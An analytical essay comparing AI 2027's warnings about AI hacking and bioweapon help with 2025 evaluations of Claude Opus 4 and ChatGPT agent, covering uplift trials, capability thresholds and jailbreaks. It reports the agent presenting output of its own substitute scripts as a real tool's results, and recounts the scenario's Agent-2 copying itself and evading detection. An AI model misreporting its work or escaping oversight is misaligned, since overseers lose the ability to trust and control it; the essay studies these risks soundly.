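# AI 2027's warnings about hacking and bioweapons, compared with the record of the 2025 AI models

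## What AI 2027 warned about hacking and bioweapons

*AI 2027* is a forecast of artificial intelligence written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a new nonprofit, published it online on 3 April 2025. The story runs from mid-2025 to late 2027, then splits into two endings, one in which the leading AI company races on and one in which it slows down. According to the project's *About Us* page, the content is by Daniel Kokotajlo (who had earlier worked on scenario planning at OpenAI), Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the prose is by the blogger Scott Alexander.

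AI 2027 is mostly about AI systems that speed up AI research until they surpass people at everything, and its warnings about misuse are brief. Three sentences in the chapter for late 2025 describe a new model, Agent-1, that is good at hacking, could help terrorists design biological weapons and, according to its maker, will refuse to do such things. Because the chapter is dated, readers can compare these claims with the models that companies built in 2025.

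Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and repeatedly asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (group role-plays of how AI development might go) and comments from more than 100 people. The resulting scenario describes one of many possible paths. They made it specific because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague.

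In November 2025, the AI Futures Project added a note addressing confusion about the year in the title. At publication, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, an AI roughly as able as people across the board. Their medians, the years by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that can do all the coding work of the best engineers, a milestone on the way to general intelligence, was 2030.

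None of this weakens the two warnings much. AI 2027 calls its forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than what follows, because that part mostly extrapolates straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. In 2027, AI-assisted research starts to push progress above those trends, and from then on AI 2027 says events could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster than in its story. The Agent-1 passage falls in the earlier, more grounded period, so an error there would count against the forecast whatever the authors' median dates for general intelligence were.

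### The Agent-1 passage, claim by claim

Agent-1 belongs to OpenBrain, a fictional company that represents whichever real one is ahead. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind. The company trains Agent-1 to speed up AI research, using 4 × 10²⁷ floating-point operations (single additions and multiplications), about 200 times AI 2027's figure for GPT-4. The model's skills in hacking and weapons advice are unintended by-products of other goals.

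AI 2027 attributes Agent-1's hacking skill to the training that also teaches it other skills. A training environment is a practice ground in which a model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and the training strengthens whatever worked. The environments that teach Agent-1 to write code and browse the web on its own also make it "a good hacker". AI 2027 doesn't explain the link further, but hacking and programming involve similar work. Someone breaking into a computer reads unfamiliar code, looks for a mistake in it, runs a command and uses the result to decide what to try next, much as a good programmer does. Kokotajlo and colleagues remark elsewhere that coding is an easy domain for automatic feedback. The same is true of much of hacking, since an attempt to get in usually either works or fails. On this argument, a company that trains a strong coding model also gives it a fair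 amount of hacking skill, whether or not it intends to.

Alexander expected AI hacking to frighten people before AI bioterrorism did, partly because AI was already improving quickly at coding. He wrote this in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, which gives his own views and not the team's.

AI 2027's argument about bioweapons is looser than its argument about hacking. It says Agent-1 could offer "substantial help to terrorists designing bioweapons" because the model has expert knowledge of every field and can look things up online. Whether that help is substantial also depends on who receives it and what they could have done without it. Researchers use the term *uplift* for how much better people do a harmful task with an AI model than with the tools they already had, such as the internet. A model with expert knowledge provides no uplift if people could already find the information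 they needed, or if what they lack is manual skill.

Measuring uplift requires comparing a group that uses the model with a group that doesn't, and the ratio of their success rates can mislead on its own. If 20 people in 100 succeed with the model and 10 in 100 succeed without it, the uplift is twofold. It is also twofold if the figures are 2 and 1, but the model then adds one success per 100 people instead of ten, so the danger grows by only a tenth as much.

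AI 2027 refers to "designing" a weapon, which is the planning stage that comes before hands-on laboratory work. The two capabilities it names, knowledge and browsing, bear most directly on planning. It makes no claim about Agent-1 coaching a beginner at a lab bench.

OpenBrain "reassures the government" that it has aligned the model to refuse malicious requests. AI 2027 puts "aligned" in quotation marks, and its next paragraphs explain the doubt. OpenBrain has a written document, the Spec, that sets out the goals and rules for the model, and it trains Agent-1 to memorise the document and reason about it. By the end of this training, the model will "hopefully" refuse to help with scams or bomb-making. The company can observe the model's behaviour, but it can't look inside the model to check whether it has adopted the rules.

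AI 2027 includes a company's assurance about refusals but does not forecast that the refusals would work. A footnote in the dated edition suggests that they might not. While discussing chatbots that had turned nasty without any prompting, Kokotajlo and colleagues add that in 2025 it will still be possible to get AIs to say "all sorts of things if you try". Prompting that gets a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse is called a *jailbreak*.

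A developer worried about jailbreaks can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and also add a *classifier*, a separate model that reads the prompts or answers and blocks or flags the dangerous ones. When OpenBrain reassures the government about Agent-1 in the story, it relies on the model's training and mentions no classifier.

In the scenario, OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025 and uses it internally. It releases the model to the public in early 2026, after competitors have matched its previous one. AI 2027 acknowledges that "finishes training" is a loose expression, since companies keep updating their models. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong also pointed out that the scenario's compute forecast, a supplement, had Agent-1 in training from August 2025 until March 2026. It therefore seems fair to allow a few months' difference in either direction.

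### How the danger grows in 2027

The chapters for 2025 and 2026 describe no cyberattack or biological attack carried out with Agent-1. The frightening material comes later, involves other models, and is easy to misremember as part of the 2025 claim.

In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, which is still in development, might be able to break into AI servers, install copies of itself and evade detection without human direction if it escaped and wanted to survive. The team does not establish whether it would want to. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 from the public but shows it in February to American officials, who are most interested in cyberwarfare. Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, and together they find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. The Department of Defense sees this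 as a critical advantage, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Much of the threat comes from the number of copies, a factor AI 2027 does not mention when it describes Agent-1's hacking. Also in February, Chinese spies steal the model, and the President retaliates with cyberattacks on China's leading AI company, which have little effect.

AI 2027 returns to bioweapons in July 2027, when OpenBrain is about to release Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of a far stronger model. A week before the release, OpenBrain gives Agent-3-mini to outside evaluators. One of them fine-tunes it (trains it further) on publicly available data about biological weapons, then has it guide human amateurs through designing one. The model "looks to be scarily effective" at this. The government believes that if terrorists got hold of the model's weights, the numbers that make up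 the trained system, there would be a significant chance of it destroying civilisation. The version on OpenBrain's own servers, however, resists jailbreaks so well that terrorists can get little use out of it.

AI 2027 includes two details in the 2027 episode that are missing from the late-2025 passage on Agent-1. It describes the people receiving help as amateurs, and it distinguishes what the model can do after someone retrains it from what the public can get it to do.

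*AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, a LessWrong post from the second half of 2025, interprets what each model in the scenario could do for a terrorist. On this reading, Agent-1 could help an already capable group with known pathogens, which require no new research. Agent-2 could help experts with novel research but could not enable novices to do it, while Agent-3 probably could. A commenter had taken the scenario to mean that AIs would be professional bioweapons researchers by January 2026. The forecaster disagreed, and the passage supports the forecaster, because it describes Agent-1 helping terrorists but not doing the research for them.

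*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), by an independent observer, splits the scenario into 53 checkable predictions. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had autonomously found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. The tracker matches this hacking ability to Agent-2 and early 2027, and scores it as roughly a year early. That match seems right, because a model can be a good hacker in the scenario's late-2025 sense and still need a person to choose the target, check the work and help when it gets stuck.

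### What the wording leaves open

The main text of AI 2027 does not specify whether Agent-1 hacks as well as a teenager with downloaded tools, a working professional or a government team. In a footnote, AI 2027 predicted that on its public release Agent-1 would score 85% on Cybench, a test of 40 puzzles from professional hacking competitions, and would match a top professional team on tasks that take such a team four hours. Under the conditions of the AI Futures Project's *Security Forecast*, the model gets up to ten attempts at each of those tasks and can cost no more than the human team. This standard is demanding, but it is for puzzles, which are designed to have a solution and which nobody defends while the model works.

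The passage is also unclear on whether the AI hacks well by itself or as help to a human. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes AI hacking abilities as very strong when helping humans, but says it is unclear how good the systems were by themselves. The project evidently thought the prediction could be read either way.

"Substantial help" has the same problem, and it matters more here because a model that is useful to a trained virologist may be useless to someone who has never worked in a laboratory, and vice versa. AI developers have tried to define it more precisely with *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that a developer defines in advance and at which it must apply stronger protections. OpenAI and Anthropic both have one threshold for substantial help to novices, such as people with an undergraduate science degree, in making or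 obtaining known kinds of weapon, and a higher one for substantial help to experts in developing new threats.

The Agent-1 passage doesn't fit either threshold exactly, since terrorists may be novices, experts or a mixture. The LessWrong forecaster applied it to both groups. In the post, the forecaster predicted that substantial help to novices would arrive in late 2025 and noted that this date agreed surprisingly well with Agent-1. In the comments, the forecaster described Agent-1 as a help to capable terrorist groups. These dangers differ because there are many more novices than capable groups, but a capable group needs less help to make progress.

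A developer may give a model a *precautionary rating*, treating it as having reached a threshold because the developer cannot rule that out. Like a "may contain nuts" label, the rating is a useful warning but doesn't show that the danger is present. It would fit if Agent-1's real counterpart gave terrorists substantial help, and almost as well if the help were slight and the tests were too crude to tell.

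AI 2027 says that Agent-1 "could" offer help with bioweapons, which is a claim about the model's ability. A year without a biological attack does not refute this claim, because attackers may have been few, incompetent, or stopped by the model's refusals. A real crime committed with an AI model's help would be strong evidence of that ability, but it would go beyond what the passage claims for 2025.

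With those gaps in view, one can turn the three sentences and their date into four questions that evidence can answer.

1. **Hacking ability.** Could the best models of late 2025 do hacking tasks at the level of skilled professionals? Scores on puzzles bear on this, and so does conduct against real, defended systems, which is worth more. In each case one has to ask how much a human operator contributed.
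2. **Biological help.** Did people get markedly further towards a biological weapon with a 2025 model than with the internet alone? The answer may differ between novices and trained scientists, and between planning on paper and work in a laboratory. Comparisons of people with and without the model bear on it most directly. A model's exam results are weaker evidence, and a precautionary rating is weaker still.
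3. **Refusal.** Did the models turn down malicious requests in practice, including requests from people who worked at getting around the refusal? OpenBrain's assurance would be false if they gave way to determined users, even if they refused everyone who simply asked.
4. **Timing.** Did these abilities exist by late 2025 in a model inside a leading company, and by early 2026 in one that the public could use? If only a later model had them, the warning was early. If a model from the spring of 2025 already had them, the authors were behind events when they published.

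## Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, less than two months after AI 2027 appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day. Opus 4, the more capable of the two, was the first model to which Anthropic applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under its ordinary protections, ASL-2.

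Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer show that the model didn't give dangerous help to people with a basic scientific education. It hadn't found that the model did give such help, but its own rules required the same protections in either case. The decision seemed to confirm, about seven months early, AI 2027's prediction that a model would be able to substantially help terrorists design bioweapons by the end of 2025, but Anthropic's claim was weaker than that.

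### Why doubt was enough

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a voluntary document whose version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, ties protections to capability thresholds. The relevant threshold for Opus 4 was CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The higher threshold, CBRN-4, concerns state weapons programmes with moderate resources and their own expert teams.

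Anthropic worried that a model past the CBRN-3 threshold could greatly increase the number of people able to do damage with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate.

In one respect, CBRN-3 is harder to meet than AI 2027's description of Agent-1, which mentions only designing a weapon. CBRN-3 also covers obtaining and deploying one.

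Anthropic had to show that a new model was far enough below each threshold for ASL-2 to remain adequate. If it couldn't, it promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", move to ASL-3, and check that the model didn't need the stricter ASL-4.

The argument for such a rule is that one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. If Anthropic protects a harmless model too heavily, it pays for extra computing and sometimes blocks a biologist's legitimate question. Too little protection on a dangerous model could lead to a pandemic, and Anthropic can't take back information the model has already given out.

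The rule also suits the kind of test that Anthropic can run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety document for both models, distinguishes rule-out from rule-in evaluations. Any dangerous model ought to pass a rule-out evaluation, so a model that fails is very probably safe, but a model that passes may still be unable to guide anyone through making a real weapon. A rule-in evaluation would show that a model had crossed the threshold, but it is much harder to run because it usually needs trials with people. Anthropic concentrated on rule-out evaluations. As models improve, they start to pass these evaluations before anyone can tell whether they are dangerous, and during that time the policy defaults to ASL-3.

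Anthropic was also leaning towards ASL-3 before it had tested Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it hadn't established a need for them. It wanted to have the protections ready before they became necessary and to start finding their faults. The ASL-3 label alone is therefore poor evidence about Opus 4, and the test results are more informative, because the model might have received the label even if those results had been much less worrying.

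### The bioweapon planning trial

The most direct evidence comes from a trial that compared people with and without the model. Anthropic contracted participants through the firms SepalAI and Mercor, put them in groups of 8 to 10, and gave them up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards, so that refusals wouldn't hide what it could do. They could use its research tools and its extended thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, but got no hints about which tools to use. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the key steps.

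The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reported an uplift, which is a group's average score divided by the control group's, of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4, presumably calculated from unrounded scores. Sonnet 3.7's uplift was 1.53 under Deloitte's updated marking scheme.

Anthropic compared these ratios with two thresholds, which it attributes to its "threat analysis". An uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, and one of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. The control group scored 25%, so an uplift of 2.8 would mean a score of 70%. The Opus 4 group scored 63%, which was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

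The small number of participants seems to justify this caution. Suppose the control group had nine members, and one who scored 50% had scored 5% instead because of a bad two days. The group's average would drop from 25% to 20%, and Opus 4's uplift would rise from 2.5 to 3.15, above the 2.8 mark, with no change in the model.

Anthropic gives a ± for each average, 13 points for both the control group and the Opus 4 group, but doesn't define it in its account of the trial. The table below shows what the trial can rule out under three common meanings of ±, using 95% confidence intervals and assuming nine people in each group. The method for calculating these intervals produces a range that contains the true value 95 times in 100.

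| If ± 13 means | Opus 4 group's lead over the control group | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| the margin of a 95% confidence interval | 20 to 56 points | 1.6 to 5.4 |
| the standard deviation, or spread, of individual scores | 25 to 51 points | 1.8 to 4.1 |
| the standard error of the average | −1 to 77 points | about 1 upwards, with no upper limit |

Unless the ± is a standard error, the trial rules out that Opus 4 made no difference. The trial doesn't rule out an uplift above 2.8 under any of the three meanings of the ±, so it couldn't have cleared the model. If the ± is the margin of a confidence interval, Sonnet 4's uplift could have been anything from about 1.0 to 3.6, so the trial alone couldn't clear Sonnet 4 either.

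A score of 63% also doesn't mean a 63% chance of success, because a plan can earn marks for nine steps and fail on the tenth. Every participant made critical errors, with or without Claude. Anthropic describes written trials as much weaker substitutes for real attempts, which also depend on practical know-how, materials and persistence.

AI 2027's warning, however, was about help with designing bioweapons, and the trial is fairly good evidence for that limited claim. In the spring of 2025, people made markedly better plans with a version of Opus 4 that wasn't available to the public than with the internet alone. It is harder to tell whether the help was substantial, because all the plans had critical errors.

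### What the other tests added

Deloitte staff with extensive experience in biosecurity also spent three days red-teaming the models, playing the part of an attacker to see how much help they could get. Anthropic set no pass mark and asked for a written assessment. The experts reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon. They saw some improvement with Sonnet 4, but not enough to increase harm significantly. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried.

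The next table compares the two models on the planning trial and on three tests of the model alone.

| Test | Anthropic's marks | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (uplift) | acceptable up to 2.8; significant risk from 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | danger ruled out below 0.50, ruled in above 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | danger ruled out below 0.50, ruled in above 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.635 |
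| Bioweapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

The long virology tasks required the model to complete a complicated, many-step process without human help. Opus 4's score of 0.83 on one of them was the most worrying automated result, since it exceeded the threshold for ruling danger in. But that score was the best of five attempts, and most of the gain over Sonnet 3.7 came from the computer design part of the task. The model's laboratory protocols had improved less.

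Opus 4 did no better than earlier Claude models on 33 bioweapons questions that Deloitte staff wrote. It outperformed experts on 17 of them, compared with 18 for both Sonnet 3.7 and an older Claude model. Anthropic considers this test unreliable because people grade the answers by hand, so a difference of one question isn't meaningful, but Opus 4 was clearly far below the threshold of 27.

Other tests had become too easy to help with the decision. Opus 4 beat the expert virologists' average of 22.1% on a set of hard virology questions with images, but so did Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already judged safe to release under ASL-2. On four sets of general laboratory questions, Opus 4 matched or beat people on three and did much worse than them on the fourth, which tested interpreting figures. Anthropic also tested whether its models could get around DNA suppliers' checks on orders, and none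 completed the whole task.

### A provisional decision about biology

One team at Anthropic wrote up this evidence, another criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (who is in charge of the policy) made the decision. They concluded that Opus 4 was well below ASL-4, partly because red-teamers thought it unlikely to give experts substantial help with new kinds of weapon. They did not determine whether it had reached the CBRN-3 threshold. In its announcement, Anthropic promised to keep evaluating the model and said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 proved to be below that threshold.

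Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) called the possibility of AI helping individuals obtain such weapons "uncertain and not yet empirically established". Anthropic therefore applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution.

Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2 because Anthropic thought it could still argue that the model was below the threshold. It gave people less uplift in the trial, its virology scores were lower, and Deloitte's experts found it similar to Sonnet 3.7. But the argument is weaker because both virology scores fall between the two marks, where additional evaluation is required under Anthropic's own scheme, and because the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned further tests but didn't expect them to change its decision.

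CBRN-3 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but nearly all the published evidence was about biological ones. Anthropic ran no tests of its own for the other three. It relied on the British and American AI safety institutes for chemical risks, and on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for radiological and nuclear risks, but it doesn't publish the agency's results. Anthropic's first filters under ASL-3 dealt only with biological weapons.

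Hacking played no part in the decision, so the ASL-3 label doesn't mean that Anthropic considered Opus 4 a dangerous hacker. Anthropic had no hacking threshold in May 2025, so no hacking score could trigger ASL-3 automatically, and the lack of a hacking label isn't reassuring. The company kept cyber operations under assessment because it couldn't yet say what level of ability would call for stronger protections and thought defenders might benefit from the same skills. In June, Anthropic's *Model Report* (2025) recorded no catastrophically risky hacking ability in either model, although Claude had completed a complex network break-in test for the first time.

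### Can outsiders check the result?

In June 2025, Ho and Berg examined eight AI companies' tests for biological risk in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress. They criticised Anthropic for not publishing how it had derived the thresholds of 2.8 and 5 times in the Opus 4 trial, or the scheme it used to mark the plans. They also pointed out that five times the control group's 25% is 125%, which is possible only if scores can go above 100%, and Anthropic hadn't given their range.

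Anthropic's alternative to the mark of 5, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, has the same problem. If it means a lead of 80 percentage points over the control group, which scored 25%, the Opus 4 group would have needed 105%. Assuming that scores stop at 100%, either mark can be reached only if the control group scores 20% or less. In this trial, perfect plans from everyone who used Opus 4 would have given an uplift of only 4, short of what Anthropic calls significant additional risk, so the upper mark could not have been used to show danger. The mark of 2.8 could still be useful, but outsiders can't judge whether it should have been 2 or 4.

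The system card partly answers the complaint about secrecy. Anthropic considers some of its thresholds and results too sensitive to publish, but it shares the full assessment with its outside red-teamers and pre-release testing partners. It also describes the uplift marks as conservative because it held a written exercise to a standard similar to the one it would use for more realistic evidence.

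Ho and Berg accept that a detailed marking scheme could be dangerous to publish, but they doubt that this explains everything the companies withheld, since nobody could build a weapon from the range of possible scores. Without these details, they could do little more than trust the companies' results. They add that a company has an incentive to understate its models' biological abilities, because a worrying result brings extra restrictions. Outside evaluators, they suggest, might be more trustworthy. This suspicion applies less to Opus 4, for which Anthropic accepted the restrictions, than to Sonnet 4, for which it decided they were unnecessary.

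Outsiders knew even less about most rival models. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and credited only Anthropic with running a human uplift trial, though Ho and Berg mention one that used Meta's older Llama 3.

A more basic objection is that a good plan may be of little use to someone without laboratory skills, equipment or materials. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) responds to sceptics in general, without mentioning Ho and Berg. It cites a small laboratory trial Anthropic ran in 2024, in which eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude gave no measurable uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, and Anthropic took this as a hint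 that hands-on know-how may be less of an obstacle than many believe.

A result from eight people doing basic tasks is weak evidence. It also complicates Anthropic's argument, because if beginners do well in a laboratory without AI, the general danger is greater but AI can add less to it. By then Anthropic was helping to pay for a much larger laboratory trial.

Anthropic has better support for its argument that models had improved. It cites a 2023 experiment, similar in design to its planning trial, that found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with AI and those written with only the internet. By mid-2025 there was a difference, at least in planning.

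Ho and Berg concluded that existing tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. But the tests did make it plausible, so they thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in applying ASL-3. That seems right, since under the policy, being unable to rule out the danger was enough reason to apply the protections. Tests that leave the question open don't confirm AI 2027's warning, however.

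### New thresholds in 2026

In September 2025, Anthropic was still applying its ASL-3 filters only to the Opus 4 family. It then rewrote its whole scaling policy, effective 24 February 2026. The old policy had committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not commit the company to following the industry-wide recommendations if others don't. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops to add protections while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

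The new policy has separate thresholds for known and for new chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic labels CB-1 and CB-2.

CB-1 is close to the old CBRN-3. Both concern significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, but CB-1 leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and covers only weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that reach CB-1.

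CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. To create a new weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19, such a team would normally have to recruit one of the world's leading specialists, of whom Anthropic supposes there might be hundreds. A model reaches CB-2 if the team could use it in place of that specialist, from design to release. Anthropic revised the definition in May 2026 to more closely match the threat it had in mind.

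The old CBRN-4 threshold covered state programmes, while CB-2 also covers rich terrorist groups. But CB-2 requires a model to replace the scarcest expert, whereas a model could meet CBRN-4 by substantially speeding up work that experts were already doing.

Anthropic also changed how it makes these judgements. It still uses the AI Safety Levels as names for protections already in place, but it no longer writes lists of controls for future levels because it found them too rigid. It has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months on whether it believes its models have crossed each threshold. It also recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models won't make catastrophic attacks significantly more likely, so in principle the burden of proof remains on the company.

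Later biological tests showed progress, but not in the uplift ratio. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a virology trial in which the control group averaged 0.27 and people working with Mythos Preview averaged 0.68. That is an uplift of about 2.5 times, the same as for Opus 4. The newer model could still have been more helpful, because the trials may have differed in their tasks, participants and marking.

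Plans by people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. The help had improved, but a plan with four critical errors is still some way from a working weapon. Opus 4's score of 0.83 on the long virology tasks had caused concern in May 2025, but it is near the bottom of the range of 0.79 to 1.00 that *Section 2* lists for the models compared.

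## OpenAI's High biological rating, from ChatGPT agent onwards

OpenAI made a similar decision two months after Anthropic. On 17 July 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that uses a web browser and a computer terminal to carry out tasks by itself. This was the first release that OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology and chemistry.

This rating is more puzzling than Anthropic's. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had placed below High only a month before.

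### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a voluntary policy that the company updated on 15 April, twelve days after AI 2027 came out. It covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two levels for biology and chemistry.

A model has *High* capability if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject. The help counts only if it lets the novice do more than they could have done with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared.

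A model has *Critical* capability if it could enable an expert to develop a new threat comparable to the agents that American health authorities put in their most dangerous class. It also has *Critical* capability if it could make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish, using connected equipment and no human help.

OpenAI can release a model rated High, but it must protect the model against theft and, before offering it to the public, have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model were rated Critical, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified strong enough protections. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the tests and the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice.

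OpenAI may make an exception and relax its safeguards if another company releases a High model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI admits this publicly, doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the other company. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the framework demands and which it merely allows or encourages. They concluded, in the words of their paper's title, that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

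OpenAI also has more freedom than Anthropic over the rating itself. Anthropic's policy required it to treat a model as having passed a threshold whenever it couldn't show otherwise. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, then either decides whether a model has crossed the threshold or asks for more research. The framework mentions test scores that would suggest a model had reached High but, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, gives no details of the tests. So a precautionary rating was OpenAI's choice, and outsiders couldn't have predicted it from the scores.

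### From the June notice to the July launch

OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, that it expected upcoming models to reach the High rating and that current ones such as o3 remained below it. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that he expected some of o3's successors to reach it. He was worried about people reproducing threats that experts already know well, and he thought new kinds of threat were still beyond the models.

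ChatGPT agent followed 29 days later. It belongs to the same family as o3 and combines the existing products deep research, which searches the web at length and writes reports, and Operator, which clicks through websites as a person would. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) called the High rating precautionary, because the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm.

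The headline of Nolan (2025) in Fortune, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*, overstated the company's warning. OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule out the danger, a caveat that the article includes.

### How ChatGPT agent compared with o3

OpenAI ran several of its tests on a "helpful-only" version of the agent, which it had trained not to refuse requests. OpenAI relied on four written tests.

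The long-form biorisk questions ask for sensitive information about five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents, and used an older model to mark the answers.

Two tests concern troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment went wrong. One, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 350 virology questions with images. The other, ProtocolQA, has 108 questions that introduce a serious error into a published laboratory procedure, describe the failed result and ask how to fix it. Nineteen scientists with PhDs answered the same questions for comparison.

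The last written test covers tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a procedure or knowing someone who has. Neither OpenAI nor Gryphon Scientific has published the questions, so a model can't have memorised them.

The table also includes ten questions that SecureBio put to the agent separately, which depend on a thorough search of the scientific literature.

| Test | ChatGPT agent beside o3 | Human scores |
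|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | both above 20% at every stage, with browsing | |
| Virology troubleshooting | no higher than earlier models | average 40%, below every model |
| ProtocolQA | highest of the models | median expert 42%, above every model |
| Tacit knowledge | both between 63% and 80% | 63% for a strong PhD scientist, 80% for experts' consensus |
| Literature search questions | 4 of 10, against an average of 1.5 for o3 | |

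Most of these results are weak evidence about danger. Even GPT-4o, a much older model that OpenAI had never rated High, beat the human average on the virology questions. A model could score 20% on the long-form questions and still give answers that would be no use to anyone.

The ProtocolQA result also shows that small differences in score are weak evidence of how a model compares with experts. OpenAI originally reported that o3 with browsing scored 43%, just above the median expert. After OpenAI did more to remove contamination, where a model finds an answer online instead of working it out, the same model's score fell below the median.

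ChatGPT agent did much better than o3 only on the literature questions, and there were just ten of them. If it had been no better than o3, with a 15% chance of getting each question right, it would still have got four or more right about one time in 20. SecureBio had also chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which could exaggerate the difference.

### What the outside testers found

Eight members of SecureBio's AI group used the helpful-only agent. They judged it better than o3 on tasks that depend heavily on finding and analysing many sources, and roughly at o3's level on other tasks. It did the same as o3 on 25 selected virology questions, answering the easy ones and failing the hard ones. It did worse on 20 further questions about human pathogens and molecular biology, apparently because the product changed during testing and the agent began to answer after a few seconds instead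 of searching at length.

Two of the testers were virologists who had worked with dangerous viruses in the laboratory for six and ten years. In about ten hours with the agent, they found that it cited obscure publications more accurately than earlier models and could cover background, experimental design and practical advice in a single request. SecureBio considered some of this qualitatively new and particularly useful to a malicious person.

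The agent performed less well when it had to operate specialist tools. SecureBio asked it to use a biological design program, which it failed to install. It wrote substitute scripts and presented their results as the program's output, a failure SecureBio had also seen in o3. On a test of obtaining a pathogen despite an established control, it partly succeeded and got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models.

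OpenAI also asked Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences, whether the model could help create new threats. The company's experts found that the model summarised the published literature well but gave no significant help in designing something new, feasible and dangerous. They rated none of the model's attempts Critical.

Seven more biosafety and biosecurity experts spent three to five hours each with the helpful-only agent and rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already have laboratory experience and judgement, by cutting days of research to minutes. An inexperienced user would still need practical skills, and the agent made mistakes that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced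 person. The experts were most worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

### The study with novices

OpenAI ran a study with novices to test its safeguards. A vendor recruited contractors with backgrounds in science or technology, but not biology. Each contractor took two one-hour quizzes, one with search engines but no language model and the other with ChatGPT agent. Each quiz had 10 to 15 questions about making a known biological agent, either anthrax or the plant poison abrin.

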